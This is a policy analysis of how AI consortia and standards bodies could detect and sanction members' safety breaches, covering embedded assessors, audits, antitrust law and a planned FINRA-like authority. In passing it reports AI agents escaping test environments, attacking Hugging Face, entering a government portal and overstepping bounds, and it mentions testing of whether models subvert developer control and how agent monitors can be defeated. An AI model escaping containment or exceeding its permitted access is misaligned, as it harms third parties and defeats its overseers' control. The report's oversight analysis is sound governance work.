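The newest pledge commits companies to even less. On 4 December 2026 King Charles III hosted AI executives at Buckingham Palace to launch ten principles named after the Scottish house where he had first gathered the companies in September. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity concerned with transatlantic relations, organised the confidential talks that produced the principles.

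Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon sent representatives to the launch, according to The National. Press reports of the guests do not mention Meta or xAI. LBC's *Tech giants agree guiding principles for AI after roundtable with King* describes the companies as agreeing to the principles, but Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026) reports that none has formally signed them. Royal sources cited the companies' help with drafting and their presence at the reception as evidence of support.

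Some of the principles are demanding on paper. They say humans must make any decision to kill or convict someone, or to deny them care or liberty. They call for developers and deployers to share responsibility for harms they could have foreseen, and for international agreement on red lines for biological weapons, AI that copies itself, and attacks on critical systems. But the principles do not aim to prescribe a regulatory system, according to the launch statement carried in IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026). They come with no enforcement and no duty to report.

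Companies attended a reception but did not sign the principles, so researchers would struggle to score their compliance as Wang and colleagues did for the White House commitments. The principles could have more effect if governments adopt them. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to use his country's presidency of the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, to negotiate a global AI agreement that leaders would ratify in Manchester in November 2027.

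## How can a consortium detect and punish a member that breaks its rules?

To punish a member, a consortium needs a rule precise enough that it can clearly be broken, a way to detect a breach, a person or panel with the authority to judge it, and a sanction that harms the offender more than it harms the judges.

In the earlier example, a lab gains 5 by quietly skipping a safety test. If the rule clearly covers only half the ways of skipping it, assessors find half of the clear breaches, and the judges act on half of those, the lab pays a penalty one time in eight, so the penalty must exceed 40 to deter it. Rewriting the rule to cover every way of skipping the test would lower that threshold to 20 and would cost much less than hiring more assessors.

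### A rule precise enough to break

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like access" (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Altman did not define the phrase, and employees' access varies widely, from a receptionist's to a chief scientist's.

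When OpenAI announced its programme that November, critics complained that the evaluators could not read the company's internal messages or talk freely to its staff. OpenAI replied that there were no standards for such arrangements. The two sides broadly agreed on what access the evaluators had, but nobody could prove a breach because the promise of "employee-like access" did not specify messages or interviews. A consortium that had adopted the same wording as a rule could not have proved a breach either.

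A usable rule might require each member to admit six assessors for at least a year, let them read internal messages and risk reviews, and let them interview any employee without a manager present. An outsider could check whether a member had met each of these requirements.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary text that helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act, mixes precise and loose rules. In the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories promise to adopt a "state-of-the-art" safety framework and to confirm it at least two weeks before they put a model on the market. The deadline is easy to check, but only experts can argue about whether a framework is state of the art, and labs employ many of them.

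A vague rule is sometimes justified. A list of compulsory tests written in 2025 would have been out of date by 2026, and a lab could have passed them all while ignoring a new danger. But courts can apply a standard as loose as "reasonable care" because a judge has the authority to settle what it means, so a consortium without a judge needs more precise rules.

### Seeing the breach

Self-reporting requires the fewest resources of any detection method, but it depends on the offender to come forward. In September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all confirmed that AI agents had escaped their test environments, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). Companies sometimes report embarrassing failures, then, though not always quickly. An OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal for health insurance statistics in June, and the prime minister disclosed the incident on 23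 September.

A duty to report also needs a threshold. Fladgate cites a report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which agents had overstepped acceptable bounds. A consortium would be overwhelmed if it asked for all of them, but if it asked only for "serious" ones, each lab would decide which incidents qualified. Lighter penalties for members that report their own breaches would help only if members expected someone else to find the breaches anyway.

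Peer review assigns detection to people who understand the technology. Elon Musk proposed that labs test each other's models before release, and OpenAI and Anthropic were negotiating a binding agreement to stress-test each other's commercial models. Each would use the other's ordinary programming interface and promise not to keep its data, so neither would see how the other's models work. This avoids much of the trade-secret problem but leaves out unreleased models. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* reports that about 1,200 agents escaped OpenAI's test environment in July 2026, roughly 95% of them running an internal research model, and that hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face. A rival testing only OpenAI's commercial products would not have tested that model.

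An outside auditor has no competing product to sell, but the lab usually sets the terms. When the non-profit METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, it worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve the published text. METR disclosed this at the top of its post, but readers still couldn't tell whether the approval process had changed the text. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had accepted better terms for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), giving METR's staff more direct access to private information and more editorial independence than in earlier evaluations.

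An audit has to protect both the lab's secrets and the auditor's test questions, since a lab that saw the questions could train a model to pass them. AVERI, an audit organisation led by a former OpenAI policy researcher, ran a pilot with Google DeepMind in which Google could not see the evaluator's prompts (MINT Research, *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, 2026).

A lab can also decline an audit that no law requires. Anthropic had previously worked with the UK's AI Security Institute, but did not give it Claude Mythos 5.1 to test before release. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reported concern among British officials, who had no power to require the test.

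### Assessors inside the lab

Assessors who work inside a lab can see unreleased models and ask questions that an outside tester wouldn't know to ask. Even a short stay can be productive. In a three-week exercise listed in METR's *Updates*, one employee from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, attacked OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

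On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a blog post that quotes the terms at length, sets out what each will do:

- Apollo Research will place six people at OpenAI for four months. They will test four claims, such as whether training gave models a reason to subvert their developers' control and whether monitors would notice if they tried.
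- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, awaits agreement on its scope.
- Transluce will spend about six weeks examining the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, with a longer follow-up planned for early 2027.
- Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

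The assessors can use some of the same resources as OpenAI's researchers. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, these include source code, training data, unfinished versions of models and records from monitoring systems. OpenAI presented the programme as part of its commitments under the White House accord.

Critics objected mainly to the limits on the assessors. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that their scopes were very narrow, that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must inform OpenAI before any substantial conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. This rule might well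 deter an employee from complaining about a manager.

OpenAI had also recently fired three safety employees, who objected to the new terms. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's contact for two outside evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face break-in. He called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. thezvi adds that none of the four assignments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, and a breach of those is what a consortium would most want to detect.

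OpenAI replied that it expects to deepen the relationships and help establish best practices across the industry. It said that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and request official statements about things they learn informally. Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal, which warns readers but doesn't tell them what the employee said.

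Anthropic's programme, announced a month earlier, gives METR wider access. The table compares it with Apollo's agreement, the fullest of OpenAI's four.

| | Apollo Research at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| People | Six | Six |
| Subject | Four claims about models subverting control | Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices |
| Contact with staff | Employees whom OpenAI approves | Anthropic encourages staff to treat the team like colleagues |
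| Off limits | Whatever OpenAI withholds for security, feasibility or intellectual property | Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture |
| Publication | Two reports, from which OpenAI can have confidential evidence removed | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrowly defined cuts |
| If the lab cuts something | Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions | METR can publicly dispute the cuts |

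OpenAI agreed not to hide information merely because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. But a category as broad as intellectual property leaves much more room for argument than Anthropic's shorter list.

METR's terms are the exception even at Anthropic. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity group reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's latest risk report, is in that tier.

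Anthropic compares the scheme to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs argued that the comparison counts against the company, because banks get rotating teams and decades of examined process, while six people at a frontier lab will struggle even to read the documents. Both labs also chose their own examiners, which a bank can't do.

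Anthropic requires its evaluators, among other conditions, to own no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. The American Conservative's opinion article *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* questions their independence. It says METR gets some of its money from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker whose co-founder now works at Anthropic. It also says Anthropic has a deal worth $1 billion over five years with Accenture, whose AI business Faculty is another evaluator. An indirect link through a donor is a weak reason to distrust METR, which has published critical findings about several labs. The Accenture deal is a much better reason to discount Faculty's verdicts, if the figure is right.

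OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to a report in The Information that thezvi cites. Goodfire declined. A consortium could reduce these conflicts of interest by choosing the assessors itself, paying them from members' dues and rotating them between labs.

### Someone entitled to judge

An assessor can establish what a lab did, but someone else must decide whether it broke a rule and what the consequences should be. On a board like the Frontier Model Forum's, the judges would be employees of the accused company's competitors. They might be lenient because their own employers could be accused next, or harsh because a penalty would weaken a rival. In either case, the accused company could dismiss the verdict as biased.

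A panel of outsiders, such as retired judges and independent engineers, would have neither motive if members couldn't remove them. Each member could sign a contract on joining that commits it to accept the panel's rulings as binding arbitration, which courts generally enforce. The contract would also keep members liable after they resign for anything they did as members. Such a contract would be weaker than FINRA's statutory powers, because a lab could refuse to sign or could leave before its next breach.

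The panel would also need to see the full evidence. If a lab can remove confidential material from an assessor's report, the panel must be able to read the complete version under a confidentiality agreement. Otherwise, it would be judging only what the accused lab chose to leave in.

### A sanction that hurts the offender more

Private pressure is very easy for the judges to apply. It works best on executives who meet often and fear worse consequences, as it did at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant after the regulator closed it. Publishing a finding is harsher because customers, investors and recruits can act on it, but other members may resist publication if they think the public will blame the whole industry.

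Withdrawing a label puts little burden on the judges. It hurts the offender only to the extent that its customers care about the label, so it has no effect if no buyer asks for one.

Fines need not harm the other members, but an offender can resign instead of paying. The consortium can prevent this by requiring each member to place a deposit with an independent agent on joining and forfeit it if the panel finds a breach. In the example of the skipped test, where the chance of punishment is one in eight, the deposit would have to be larger than 40.

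Expelling a member often harms the remaining members more than tolerating the breach, so expulsion is a poor threat for routine use. A consortium could instead suspend the offender's access to shared warnings, but if those warnings concern jailbreaks, much of the harm would fall on the offender's users.

Few AI consortia have published rules that include any of these sanctions. The Responsible AI Institute can revoke a badge. NIST promises "appropriate action" over misleading statements about membership. C2PA suspends the voting rights of paying members that have not taken part for three months, which penalizes absence rather than unsafe conduct. The Partnership on AI, the Global Partnership on AI, the Frontier Model Forum, the AI Alliance and the Open Secure AI Alliance do not publicly describe any penalty, and none of these eight bodies publishes a scale of fines.

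### What antitrust law allows

A consortium of competitors must also avoid breaking antitrust law when it enforces its rules. The US Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, including those between competitors to fix prices or limit output, as illegal "per se", meaning that companies can't defend them by pointing to good effects. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

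If six labs agreed to hold back every new model for two months, a court could see this as competitors agreeing to limit output. Holland & Knight warns that a safety motive probably wouldn't protect an agreement of the kind that courts treat as illegal per se. The Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in 1978, when a society of engineers argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe construction. Labs run much less legal risk if they jointly pay for safety research but each decide their own release dates.

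Excluding a rival also carries legal risk. In 1985 the Supreme Court considered a buying cooperative's expulsion of an office supplies shop. It held that expulsion is not automatically unlawful, but might be if the group has market power or controls something a firm needs to compete. A consortium of the leading labs could easily fit that description. Expulsion frightens a member most when the member can't do without the consortium, but that is also when an expelled member has its best legal case. AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel* cites a similar argument about Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gives selected partners exclusive access to a powerful model for finding security flaws.

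Courts normally judge standard-setting under the rule of reason, since common standards help buyers compare products, but they also look at how the group reached its decision. In a 1988 Supreme Court case, makers of steel electrical conduit had filled a fire-safety association's meeting with new members recruited to vote against plastic conduit, and the Court let the verdict against the main company stand. An AI consortium that sells votes should be able to show that it based its standard on technical evidence rather than the interests of its largest payers.

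The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives research ventures and standards organisations some protection from antitrust liability. Those that register face the rule of reason and ordinary damages instead of triple. But a standards organisation's protection does not extend to the companies taking part, so it would do little for labs that used a standard to coordinate their launches.

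Official guidance is limited. The two federal antitrust agencies, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice, withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, urged them to fill the gap with advice on AI safety. The agencies asked for public comments in February 2026, as the Mercatus Center notes, but had issued nothing new by August.

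A 2014 statement on cybersecurity is still useful because it explains that companies can usually share technical information about threats without antitrust trouble. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes it as a good model for sharing vulnerabilities and incident reports, but not for agreements about release dates or the pace of development. A consortium can also ask the Department of Justice whether it would object to a specific plan. A favourable answer would reassure members, though state governments and private companies could still sue.

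European competition law has a similar ban on restrictive agreements. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a standard will normally be lawful if anyone affected can take part in writing it, the process is transparent, nobody has to comply, and everyone can use it on fair terms. The condition that nobody has to comply is a problem for any consortium with penalties. An enforceable standard could still be legal, but the consortium's members would have to show that it does not restrict competition or that its benefits justify the restriction.

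### The dispute over a waiver

Amodei's September essay proposed that frontier labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of AI progress. He acknowledged that some of this would be "legally challenging" and wrote that the US government would need to issue a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Three months earlier, according to Lawfare, Anthropic had said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

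The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both new regulations and an antitrust exemption, because the combination would protect them from competitors. He was speaking for himself and did not name Anthropic. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said that his company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver to do so, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objected to a few companies writing the rules "behind an antitrust waiver".

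Other officials thought the existing law was sufficient. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered a meeting to any lab with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, who held the post under President Biden, said that legitimate work on safety and security needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the dispute suggests.

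Felstead (2026), however, argues in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that labs hold back from cooperating because they fear liability. This fear can deter them even if they would win in court, because lawsuits are expensive and the penalties are severe. Clear guidance would relieve much of the fear.

Amodei and Lehane were partly talking about different things. Lehane is probably right that labs can discuss jailbreaks, tests and incidents without a waiver. But none of the officials offered any assurance about a joint slowdown, the part of Amodei's plan that would cost labs the most and most resembles a cartel. The request also seems to have grown. In October, Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption permitting a coordinated slowdown. Some lawmakers were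 sceptical too, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

The government could avoid the problem by imposing the delay itself, since a company that obeys a law is not conspiring with its competitors. Without such a law or a waiver, a consortium would be safer requiring members to pass a given test before release, and letting them decide when to attempt it, than setting release dates.

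### Buyers, insurers and the law

Customers can punish a lab without any vote by its competitors. If large banks and government departments bought AI only from companies in good standing with a consortium, a lab that lost its standing would lose sales the same week. Each buyer would have to decide independently, because an agreement among buyers to boycott a seller raises antitrust problems too.

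Insurers have an even better reason to check, since they pay when something goes wrong. Nuclear plant owners already pay premiums that depend partly on their inspection grades. The AI equivalent is at an early stage. Fathom, a non-profit that works on AI oversight, lists Armilla on its *Partnerships* page. Armilla is a specialist AI insurer that also offers third-party testing. Such cover suits a company whose chatbot might give a customer bad advice. It would do less to discipline a frontier lab, because no insurer could pay for the worst accidents and the largest labs can pay for the small ones themselves.

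A law can require audits while leaving private organisations to carry them out. Illinois passed such a law, SB 315, in July 2026. From January 2028, frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must commission independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries. These developers will still be able to choose their auditors, but they won't be able to decline an audit the way Anthropic declined the British test. A consortium could support the law by setting minimum qualifications for auditors and publishing the names of those that meet them.

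The EU's code of practice ties a voluntary text more closely to law. The AI Act places duties on all providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and the code sets out one way of meeting those duties. Independent experts appointed by the Commission led the drafting, with comments from companies and civil society, so the companies that sign the code did not control its contents. A provider that refuses to sign must show by other means that it complies with the Act. Meta refused to sign in 2025 and remained subject to the Act's duties.

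A company cannot escape penalties by abandoning the code, because the Commission can still fine it for breaking the Act. Leaving also removes a convenient way of proving compliance. Signatories must send the EU's AI Office their safety frameworks and reports on how they have applied them, so a public authority receives evidence that the Frontier Model Forum's members share only with each other, if at all.

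Legal backing does not guarantee sincere compliance. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi worries that labs will treat legally required risk reports as paperwork, and points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's SB 53 and kept a separate policy of its own. A regulator needs enough skilled staff to tell sincere compliance from paperwork. The experts who led the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter asked the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people and to recruit them faster, at higher pay than government usually offers.

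## Would the standards body planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic be able to enforce its rules?

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want to model their standards body on FINRA, but the plan that leaked in September 2026 leaves out the legal powers that allow FINRA to punish its members. The proposal that the plan grew out of included some of those powers.

### What Hassabis proposed

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (14 July 2026), Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, urged the United States to set up a standards body for frontier AI under federal oversight. AI companies would provide most of the money, because the body would have to compete with them for engineers and pay for the computing power that large tests need. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. According to Axios' *Google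 DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, he wanted independent members to form a majority and hoped the body would be working before the end of the year.

The body would choose benchmarks and set a threshold for each. A model that reached the thresholds would count as "Frontier-class", regardless of its country of origin or whether the public could download it. All other models would be exempt. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological threats, and signs that an AI agent was deceiving people or evading its safeguards. The labs would help write the tests at first, but the body would later write its own and keep them secret.

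At first, labs would voluntarily share each frontier model for review "up to 30 days before release". Once the tests had proved effective, a frontier model would have to pass them before deployment in the US market. Hassabis also wanted the body to be able to coordinate a slowdown among the labs if the danger became serious enough.

The phrase "up to 30 days" sets a maximum, so a lab that handed over a model the day before launch would comply. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, described the same proposal as asking for at least 30 days, which would make that lab 29 days late. The difference hardly matters while the review is voluntary, but a compulsory rule would have to specify whether 30 days is a maximum or a minimum.

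Hassabis did not say who would decide that the tests had proved themselves, or by when. Yoshua Bengio, a deep-learning pioneer who now runs the science at the safety non-profit LawZero, told journalists that he understood the pragmatic case for starting with a voluntary scheme but wanted a clear roadmap to a mandatory one. Nobody has settled how to measure the dangers of a frontier model, so a lab that opposed a mandatory scheme could argue for years that the tests weren't ready.

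Three weeks before the essay, Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) set out a similar idea in more legal detail. Any company that had developed a frontier model would become a member of a "frontier AI regulatory organization", which would write binding rules that a government agency could veto. Independent auditors would check each year whether a lab had followed its own published safety framework. The paper is less strict about these audits than about the rules, and Walker (2026) calls the audits voluntary in Google's introduction to the paper, *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*.

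### How the government dropped out

People who rarely agree praised the essay. Satya Nadella of Microsoft endorsed it, Sam Altman and Elon Musk called it thoughtful, and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser and a critic of most technology regulation, preferred its proposal to direct government control. Bloomberg then reported that the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had helped develop a version of the plan in which the SEC would supervise the body, as it supervises FINRA. The White House chief of staff was reviewing that version.

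The government drafted an executive order, but it stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed new rules, according to 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, which relays reporting by The Information. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before it got any more involved.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* reported on 15 September that OpenAI had confirmed the three companies were working together. Nine days later The Information reported that the body was tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and due to launch in late 2026 or early 2027. By early December there was no public sign that it had launched, and none of the three companies had announced the body's rules.

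The authority would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, and certify auditors. It would also work out how labs should carry out their existing safety promises. The working group had not decided whether the authority should test models itself. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, already does some testing, but some members of the group thought it lacked the resources to keep up. The group also had not decided who could join the authority or how it would divide the work with CAISI.

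The candidates for chief executive, chair and other senior posts included Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to Trump; Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under Biden; and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reported that the companies had already approached Krishnan and Prabhakar, but that others on the list had apparently heard nothing. A politician both parties respect could help the body gain legal powers later.

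Two candidates for scientific adviser know the technical work much better, but each has a conflict of interest. Beth Barnes founded METR, which would presumably want to be certified by the authority. Paul Christiano sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation and advises CAISI.

### The comparison with FINRA

| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal, once compulsory | Planned authority, as reported | Frontier Model Forum |
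|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must firms take part? | Yes, if they deal with the public | Yes, to deploy a frontier model in the US | Undecided | No |
| Do its rules have legal force? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Supervising agency | SEC | A federal agency, not named | None | None |
| Fines | Yes | None described | None described | None described |
| Strongest sanction | Expelling a firm or barring a person | Keeping a model off the US market | None described | None described |

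Hassabis's proposal has no fines and little need for them, because being unable to sell a new model in the United States would cost a lab far more than a regulator's usual fine. But that sales ban, the proposal's only penalty, required a law, and the proposal lost it when the government dropped out.

*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026), by a lawyer who had proposed such a body in April, argues that a self-regulatory organisation left alone has an incentive to write one set of rules that satisfies its legal duties and then stop. It keeps working if it knows that the supervising agency will otherwise write the rules, because the industry would rather write them itself. US courts also require government approval before a private body's rules can bind anyone. Thomas found that enforcement was the least developed part even of the plans that included government supervision. Most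 would require models to meet a standard before release, but they did not describe who would check or what would happen to a developer that refused.

Critics of FINRA think it is too soft. Senator Elizabeth Warren has accused it of favouring the brokerages that fund it, and Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that some large firms find an occasional fine of several million dollars cheaper than complying. When FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted", it labelled none in the first year, although SLCG Economic Consulting counted at least 13 that seemed to qualify. SLCG advises firms that litigate over securities, so it isn't neutral. Kahn, who collected these complaints, still concluded that a body like FINRA might be the best the administration would accept. The planned authority would begin with fewer powers than FINRA has.

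### What it would add to the Forum

The three companies already belong to the Frontier Model Forum. A person who had worked with the Forum told The Information that new bodies don't necessarily solve the problem and that companies and policymakers sometimes create them in response to public worry.

The new authority would still do several things the Forum doesn't. The most useful may be specifying what the labs' existing promises require. If it had defined "employee-like access" before OpenAI's assessors arrived in November, critics could have shown whether OpenAI had kept its promise. Certified auditors would then make breaches easier to find.

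In the example of the skipped safety test, a breach was punished only one time in eight, so the penalty had to exceed 40 to outweigh a gain of 5. If the authority made the rule clear and its auditors found 90% of breaches, while the judges still acted on half of those, the chance of punishment would rise to 45% and a penalty of just over 11 would be enough. But the reported plan includes no penalty and no judge to impose one.

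Publicity could partly replace enforcement by a judge, but only if the authority published its findings. Google's June paper instead proposed that final audit reports go to the body in confidence, after the company had had a chance to correct the problems. The paper's reason was that criminals could misuse security findings. That is a good reason to keep a report on how a lab guards its model weights confidential, but a weak one for hiding that a lab skipped a test.

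If the authority does test models itself, it will face two problems that auditors of paperwork don't. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, who include former officials and a technology policy specialist, warn in their Council on Foreign Relations article *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that a body with early access to every lab's models would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. They add that a single test tells buyers little about a model that its developer keeps changing. They would rather certify a lab's processes and monitor its models continuously. Process certification has a poor record in the chemical industry, where auditors approved management systems but emissions didn't measurably fall, so most of the benefit would have to come from the monitoring.

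The monitoring would need access that a lab couldn't withdraw. Labs now grant access one release at a time, under confidentiality agreements, and can refuse it. Nguyen and his colleagues propose multi-year contracts that tie a lab's funding to access, including access to models it uses only internally, so that the lab couldn't quietly withdraw either one. The three companies could sign such contracts without waiting for Congress. Adding the deposit and outside panel described earlier would give the authority a modest penalty and someone to impose it, though a lab could still refuse to renew its contract.

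### Rules that keep rivals out

Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, accused the big American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to who writes them and whose interests they protect.

A fixed compliance cost is a heavier burden for small companies than for large ones. If preparing a model for review costs $5 million, a lab with revenue of $50 billion spends 0.01% of it, while a start-up with revenue of $20 million spends a quarter. The same rule therefore threatens only the start-up. Incumbents also know the tests because they helped design them, and Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* notes that they already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts that certification requires.

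Hassabis's answer is to exempt models below the frontier, which would cover nearly every start-up and university. This is a good answer on cost, because a company that can pay to train a frontier model can also pay for a review, as Thomas also argues.

The exemption makes the threshold important, and Google's two documents differ on how to set it. Hassabis wanted the body to update its benchmarks regularly to keep pace with AI. If that means raising the threshold as models improve, small developers will stay exempt, but so will a 2028 open model that matches the best models of 2026, even if those could help someone attack a power grid. Google's June paper favored a test of whether a model can meaningfully help with cyberattacks or with making weapons of mass destruction. This fixed threshold would cover the open model, but also more small developers each year as the technology gets cheaper.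 Hassabis told Axios in July that open-source models could have dangerous cyber and biological capabilities within 18 months, so the choice will matter soon.

Thomas would leave the threshold to the supervising agency because incumbents have an interest in where it is set. The planned authority has no supervising agency, so its own staff or members would presumably have to set the threshold.

The first round of assessments is not expected to include Meta or most open-source developers, although the authority might assess them later if their models reach the threshold. The three founders would therefore burden mainly themselves at first, which is unusual for a cartel. The danger would come later, if the authority applied its rules to companies that had no part in writing them. Hassabis's board had seats for open-source developers, but no report shows that the authority would keep them. Meta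 may not want a seat, since Zuckerberg's position is that each company should be responsible for the safety of its own products.

Gomez has commercial interests too. BetaKit's *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI* quotes his co-founder's promise to keep releasing open-weight models. Strict testing might slow those releases. But his position has been consistent. *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026) reports that he wanted the public and governments to find solutions in consultation with industry. Two months later, Cohere signed the Paris call, which includes a request for oversight by national authorities.

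### Who would pay

Nguyen and his colleagues compare a watchdog funded by AI companies to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Bond issuers paid the agencies to rate their bonds, and the agencies gave top ratings to mortgage investments that later collapsed. To limit this conflict of interest, FINRA has a board with 12 public members and 10 industry members, according to Thomas. Nguyen's group doubts that this is enough, since public members can acquire conflicts of interest too. They want money from outside the industry to fund the work of defining what "safe" means, with the labs paying only for shared testing equipment.

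The body's costs would make enforcement difficult. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, so a staff of 100 would cost $100 million a year, excluding testing. That is roughly 33 times the Forum's dues in fiscal 2025. If the three labs split the bill equally and one left in protest at a ruling, the body would lose a third of its income, which few philanthropies could replace every year.

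Thomas suggests a charge on the companies that sell computing power, which would pass the cost on to everyone who uses AI. No single lab could then threaten the budget by leaving. But only a government can impose the charge, so the authority as reported could not use it.

### A government agency instead

In the summer of 2026, Dario Amodei asked for a public agency like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must certify an aircraft design before airlines can fly it. The agency would be able to block unsafe models from the day it opened, with no voluntary stage. In his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he also wanted the government to be able to block risky training, and labs to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

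An agency avoids the problem that defeats most consortia, which is that members can resign. It also removes the competitive disadvantage of being careful. Financial Express' *Who will put on the brakes first?* argues that if every developer has the same duties, OpenAI need not fear that delaying a risky system will help Anthropic. OpenAI's own June paper, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, says that the world needs more than voluntary commitments, which is hard to reconcile with a standards body that relies only on them.

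The US government can already stop a model release. In June 2026 an export-control order froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their return with no established procedure to follow. If an agency published rules, labs would at least know what they had to do.

One argument against an agency is pay, since Congress does not usually let civil servants earn $1 million a year. Thomas adds that the president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, so he thinks the private board of a self-regulatory organisation would give better protection from political pressure. CAISI's recent history supports his view. The administration replaced its first choice of director because he had once worked for Anthropic, and the next director resigned in July after about three months.

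The FAA's record isn't perfect either. It certified the Boeing 737 Max, which Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* cites as a failure of self-regulation because Boeing hid the aircraft's limitations while trying to catch up with Airbus. An agency that relies on a company for information can miss what the company conceals, so a government AI agency would need assessors inside the labs as much as a private body would.

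Other governments may act first. On 10 November Australia announced that it would legislate safety duties for every frontier AI company that operates there, with a new regulator and "significant penalties", according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). The duties would include independent evaluation and rapid reporting of incidents. The government has not yet published a bill, a threshold or a start date. A lab could avoid these duties by leaving the Australian market, and some might because it is small, but few could afford to leave the American market if similar duties applied there.

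Altman suggested in the *Financial Times* a US-led international forum comparable to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. It would certify countries and companies, and could use access to frontier models and markets to persuade them to comply. That would be a stronger sanction than any reported for the body OpenAI is helping to plan, but governments would have to agree to create the forum.

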